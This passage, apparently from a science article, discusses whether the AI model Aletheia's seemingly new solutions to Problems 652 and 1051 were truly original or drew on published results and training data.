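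Feng and colleagues consider it plausible that people had already found even Aletheia's four apparently new solutions but never published them because they didn't seem important. Solutions that were never written down can't have been in Aletheia's training data. But if a solution follows from a more general published theorem, the model may have learned the theorem and needed only to apply it. The solution to Problem 652, one of the four, follows almost immediately from published results.

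Even a thorough search for a whole solution reveals little about whether its parts were in the training data. Aletheia's solution to Problem 1051, which Feng and colleagues consider its most interesting, doesn't seem to follow any earlier human proof, but it uses a classical criterion due to Kurt Mahler. Finding no precedent for such a proof is evidence that the model combined the parts itself. Only Google can search the training data to check which parts the model had seen and how close together they were.
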